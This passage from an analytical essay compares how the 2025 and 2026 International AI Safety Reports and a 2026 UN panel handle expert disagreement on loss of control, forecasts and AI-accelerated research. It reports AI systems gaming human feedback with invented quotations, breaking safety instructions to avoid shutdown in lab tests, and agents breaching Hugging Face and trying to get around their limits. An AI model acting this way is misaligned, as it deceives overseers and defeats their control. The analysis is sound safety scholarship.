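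The 2026 edition gives two reasons to doubt this scenario. AI systems often struggle with problems unlike those in their training data, which would be a serious weakness in research, where the aim is to find something new. A shortage of energy or computing power could also limit the gains.

To make the fastest scenario concrete, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the time horizon doubles and that each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before. They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". If it means that each doubling takes 10% less time, the total time for n doublings is

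total time = T × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

where T is the length of the first doubling and q is 0.9. The OECD paper starts from software tasks of 137 minutes at a 50% success rate, with a first doubling of seven months. The table uses the formula to calculate how long it would take to reach month-long software tasks, and adds the dates that Hobbs and colleagues give for the scenario as a whole.

| Change in the length of each doubling | Time to reach month-long software tasks | Date for the full scenario |
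|---|---|---|
| None | 58 months | 2037 |
| 3% shorter | 52 months | 2034 |
| 10% shorter | 41 months | 2030 |
| 30% shorter | 22 months | 2027 |

The full scenario could arrive a decade earlier or later, depending on a number that nobody has measured. Hobbs and colleagues also count a month as about 730 hours, more than four times a normal working month, so agents would be able to do a person's month-long work tasks sooner than the table suggests.

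The formula cannot describe real progress indefinitely, because with q at 0.9 it would fit any number of doublings into 70 months. The OECD team stopped at month-long tasks because they thought the time horizon was not a useful measure beyond that.

If doublings started coming faster, that would not prove that AI was speeding up AI research. Redwood Research suggests that agents' ability to notice and correct their own mistakes could also be the cause. Such agents can keep working on a long task until they succeed, so each doubling may be easier than the last. Redwood thinks this is already happening at the 50% success rate for some large software tasks that are easy to check.

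The OECD paper also gives the edition less independent support than it might seem. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, and seven of them, Bengio and six of his senior advisers, had roles in the 2026 edition. Hobbs and colleagues also thanked the edition's lead writers for their input. They published the paper on 3 February 2026, the day the edition came out.

Most of the experts expected progress by 2030 to fall between the slower and continued scenarios. Some also considered the fastest scenario plausible, while others doubted that AI would match human abilities even within decades.

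### What companies and researchers found in 2026

In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their research AI was doing. These figures help fill the gap the edition identified, but the companies produced most of them themselves.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it, so the estimate depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own work.

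Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace, which is more informative about the feedback loop because a company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and progress only modestly faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the formula from the ten-day project gives a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace, and two-thirds to triple it.

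This calculation leaves out some ways AI could help, such as speeding up work that people still lead or running useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But it shows that AI-led work could rise a lot while the pace of progress changes only modestly.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements.

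OpenAI's other figures make the claim less impressive. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed human intervention. In October, by OpenAI's estimate, the agents completed only 35% of tasks of that length without help. Such agents may still save researchers time, but a researcher has to be available to help them.

Kirgis and colleagues provided a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

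Two case studies cannot show how often agents would fail, and authors may judge harshly when others answer their questions. Still, the result fits the edition's point about ambiguous goals, because the agents could carry out the work but did not produce research the authors would accept.

The 2026 evidence makes the claim of "minimal empirical understanding" partly out of date. There are now estimates of how much AI research is led by agents and how often they complete it without help. How much agents speed up progress is still poorly understood, and Anthropic's finding on pace is one company's assessment of itself. An outside group could check that finding if companies shared records of how long their projects took and how much computing power they used, before and after adopting AI agents.

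In a paper that Exame reported on in September 2026, more than 20 researchers wrote that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. Projects of that length mattered to the superforecasters, but this would be too late for the forecasting survey's scenario, which asked what would follow if AI matched top human researchers by 2027.

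## How the reports recorded disagreement among experts

The forecasters in METR's survey gave numbers, so readers could see how much they disagreed. The Report describes disagreement about loss of control mostly in words. The wording changed between the first and second editions, and some changes make it harder to tell what experts think.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

| Subject | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
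|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of loss of control | Some experts find it implausible, some "likely to occur", and some a "modest-likelihood risk" | Some find it implausible, others "sufficiently likely" to merit attention |
| Current AI systems | "Broad consensus" that they lack the necessary capabilities | Early signs of these capabilities, but not at the levels needed |
| Pace of progress | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Slower, unchanged or much faster, with possible causes for each |
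| Meaning of loss of control | No clear path to regaining control | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| Relevant capabilities listed | Ten | Seven |

The 2026 wording on likelihood is closer to the decision a government has to make. If p is the chance of loss of control, L the harm that preparation would prevent and C the cost of preparing, then preparation is worthwhile when

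p × L > C

If the harm is 100 times the cost, a 1% chance is enough. Officials can therefore agree to prepare without agreeing on the probability.

But the new wording groups someone who thinks the chance of loss of control is 2% with someone who thinks it is 60%. The report no longer mentions separately the experts who consider loss of control likely, so a reader cannot tell whether that group grew or shrank during 2025, a year of rapid progress in AI agents.

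The change on current systems has a clearer benefit, because a plain statement about what AI can do is easier to check than a statement about what experts believe. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, readers could compare the break-in with the 2026 edition's claim about capabilities. The break-in could not have shown whether there had been a "broad consensus" in 2025. However, the 2026 wording doesn't indicate how many experts accept the claim.

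This change is also smaller than it looks. The body of the first edition had already stated that existing systems could not undermine human control and that experts agreed. The "broad consensus" wording comes from the executive summary. More importantly, the second edition is less reassuring because it mentions early signs of the relevant capabilities.

The shorter list of capabilities leaves out AI development, offensive hacking and general research, which were on the 2025 list. All three still matter, and hacking was central to the July breach. The second edition covers hacking and AI research elsewhere, but someone who reads only the loss-of-control chapter could underestimate their importance.

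The contributors also became less open about their own differences. An introductory page in the first edition states that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The equivalent page in the 2026 edition describes the review process in more detail but does not say that they disagree.

### What the Report means by "some experts"

The first edition describes three groups of experts with different views on loss of control, but cites no source for any of them. A reader cannot find out who belongs to each group, how large it is or how its members reached their view. Describing the groups in three equal clauses also makes them look about the same size, which may be wrong.

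The first edition also gives no number for "likely" or "modest-likelihood", so readers could infer very different probabilities from the same sentence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which inspired the Report, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

The International AI Safety Report helps explain why experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control. It separates whether AI systems will become capable of undermining control from whether they would use that ability. The first question depends heavily on the pace of progress. According to the report, sufficient capabilities can't be ruled out within several years if progress is extremely rapid, but they are unlikely to arrive that soon otherwise. Much of the disagreement about loss of control therefore comes from different expectations of how fast AI will improve.

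He presents evidence on both sides of the second question. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of their output, and those judgements become less reliable as the work gets harder. In one experiment, people had limited time to rate an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write more convincing but less accurate ones, some with invented quotations. But human feedback has also greatly reduced offensive output, and AI tools can help people give better feedback.

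He treats mathematical arguments the same way. Some models suggest that most goals would give a sufficiently capable system a reason to avoid human control, because a person in control might interfere. But some of the main models wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to learn any goal consistent with its training, so they cannot show how likely this behaviour is in practice. An explanation like this gives readers enough detail to judge the dispute for themselves, which they couldn't do if told only what "some experts" think.

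The first edition also separates "active" loss of control, in which an AI system undermines oversight, from "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop checking them. Its detailed discussion of likelihood covers only the active kind. An expert who thinks a rogue AI is implausible might still worry that a government will rely on advice nobody understands.

The second edition's table of limitations uses the phrase "most experts agree." The writers could have surveyed experts to check this, but the table cites no survey, so the best evidence of agreement is probably the review process. If a claim survived review, few reviewers can have objected strongly. But some may have said nothing because the claim was outside their field, and people who agree to work on an AI safety report may not be typical of AI researchers.

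A short anonymous poll would have been better evidence of how much the contributors disagreed. It could have asked each of them for a probability of loss of control by 2030 and shown the spread of answers, along with the respondents' fields. It would not have produced a reliable forecast.

The second edition added numbers on a related subject, the pace of AI progress, which the first edition had described only as "slow", "rapid" or "extremely rapid". The additions were a forecasting pilot and scenarios from the OECD. In his foreword, Bengio explains that the report uses forecasts and scenarios from outside organisations to show the range of possible outcomes. Readers can check these later against what happens, although the samples were small.

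### The range of views inside the project

The contributors' own publications show how much the phrase "some experts" can cover.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to both editions, and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write both, accept that AI methods may improve quickly but expect organisations to take decades to change how they work. Factories had electricity long before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm.

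They also think people can keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as limiting a system's permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. A system with badly wrong goals would probably fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. Some of the 2026 evidence supports them. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its research pace, even as Claude took the lead on a quarter of the work.

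Tom Davidson, who was in the writing group for the second edition, takes rapid change more seriously. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson ask whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. Their argument depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles.

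Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In the simplest version of this model,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^((1 − r)/r)

If r is 1.2, each doubling in efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer, and progress slows. Eth and Davidson consider a value above 1 plausible. The calculation leaves out the computing power experiments need, which may be the strongest objection to it.

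Davidson and the two sceptics could all be partly right. Research might speed up greatly inside a few AI companies while hospitals and government offices still take decades to reorganise.

Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to both editions, worries more about what happens once AI systems are more intelligent than people. In a BBC interview in December 2024, he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. He argued that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He has also pointed out that many copies of a model can learn different things and directly combine what they have learned, whereas people have to explain it to each other in words.

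His estimate is a personal judgement, and intelligence alone does not give a system access to money or machines. But the argument requires only that people build something much more capable than themselves without a dependable way to control it, not that AI be hostile.

Stuart Russell, also a senior adviser to both, thinks the danger comes from giving machines fixed objectives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is off. The first edition uses this example but attributes it only to "one researcher".

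Russell's proposed solution is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action would be worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Acting has an expected value of +2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. But if the owner knows which case is true and can stop the robot, letting the owner decide has an expected value of +6, because the owner would stop the bad action. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. This works only if the owner's judgement is good and the robot remains uncertain, and nobody has shown how to build a large general-purpose model that reasons this way.

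These positions differ most on whether an AI system can gain power that nobody decided to give it. Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems if AI can't have much effect until they choose to adopt it, but it offers less protection if a system can take access for itself. The July breach is some evidence that systems can do this, although the better-designed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have stopped the agents.

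### Too alarmed or too cautious?

The interim report of May 2024 recorded an objection to its tone from Ireland's member of the Expert Advisory Panel. The member thought its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever people did, which might make policymakers less likely to act on the report.

The first edition addresses that concern directly, though perhaps not in response to this comment. In its key findings, Bengio warned that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and stressed that societies' and governments' decisions would determine the outcome. On loss of control, he noted that researchers had described the path to catastrophe only in broad terms. He added that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

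Narayanan and Kapoor raised a different objection before the second edition was published, and it applies to that edition's forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that forecasters have no similar past events to learn from and no tested theory to calculate from. A figure such as 10% may therefore look far more precise than it is.

Their objection is strong for forecasts of human extinction, but weaker for the forecasts that Bengio and colleagues used, which concerned the growth of computing power and algorithms. There are years of data on both. Bengio said he included forecasts to show a range of outcomes "despite the uncertainty involved", and the gap between the two groups of forecasters does show such a range.

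Other critics, such as Witkin and Naam, think METR's charts, the second edition's main evidence on agents, exaggerate what AI can do. Readers who find the Report too cautious can point to its projection for agents and its evidence on self-replication, since newer results soon overtook both.

Some of this caution comes from how the Report is produced. The writers rely on published evidence and send their drafts to reviewers with very different views. This makes it easier to catch exaggeration than to catch a risk nobody has measured yet.

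In the first edition, the case for caution is that policymakers also have to consider the cost of preparing and the possibility that the risk never materialises. Bengio has continued to emphasise the limits of the evidence. At a public session on the second edition, he acknowledged deep uncertainty and named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a major change since the first, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

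The choice of contributors is harder to assess. Four senior advisers to the second edition, Hinton, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, had written *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, published in *Science* in 2024. The paper warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether Bengio, as Chair, had chosen too many people who agreed with him. But he also chose Narayanan and Kapoor, and the Report's wording on loss of control is much milder than the paper's.

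### How the UN panel handled the same questions

The preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published on 1 July describes uncertainty differently from the International AI Safety Report, although some of the same people were involved in both. Bengio co-chairs the panel, and at least four other members worked on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf.

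The panel wrote that the length of certain software tasks agents can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. This range is more informative than the single seven-month rate in Bengio and colleagues' projection. The panel expected agents to complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks "soon" if the trend continued, but gave no date.

Its statements on loss of control are stronger. The panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more autonomy, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and some agents already violate instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These passages do not mention that some experts consider loss of control implausible.

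The UN report has no separate section on self-replication. For AI research, the panel relied on some of the same evidence as the second edition, including the RE-Bench result, and called it "a floor, not a ceiling" because AI had improved since. It also wrote that AI developers were reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code. The panel said this creates a feedback loop that some forecasters expect to speed up progress, and that the loop makes loss of control more likely.

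That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since the share of code that AI writes does not measure how much AI speeds up research. Bengio and colleagues had been more careful about this in February.

The panel's outlook is also less balanced than the OECD scenarios. It lists "self-improving agents" and exponential acceleration as long-term possibilities, without dates or probabilities. It notes that shortages of energy and good data could slow progress, but includes no scenario in which progress stalls.

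The panel treats disagreement differently in its chapter on economics. There it compares estimates of AI's effect on productivity and output, which range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output if AI automated everything. It also reports that experts disagree mostly about how labour markets would adapt to AI, and much less about whether AI will advance. A similar breakdown for loss of control would have been useful.

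The panel's rule for including findings may partly explain the difference. Co-chair Maria Ressa said a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included, as The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports. According to the preliminary report, no member has to endorse every point.

This may explain why the panel often describes risk as the absence of a guarantee. According to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Hinton and Narayanan could probably both accept that statement, so it suits a consensus report. But a government can learn little from it about how likely the harm is, because science cannot guarantee the safety of aircraft or medicines either, although regulators can at least use measured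 failure rates for those.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief on the Hugging Face breach, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In its press release, the panel interpreted the breach in two ways. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, while the graver concern was how developers train agents.

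Narayanan and Kapoor's work fits the first interpretation better, and Russell's fits the second. Both interpretations could be correct, and AI companies could partly test them by fixing the security failures, training new agents in the same way and checking whether those agents still try to get around their limits. If they do, better security would contain the problem without removing its cause.
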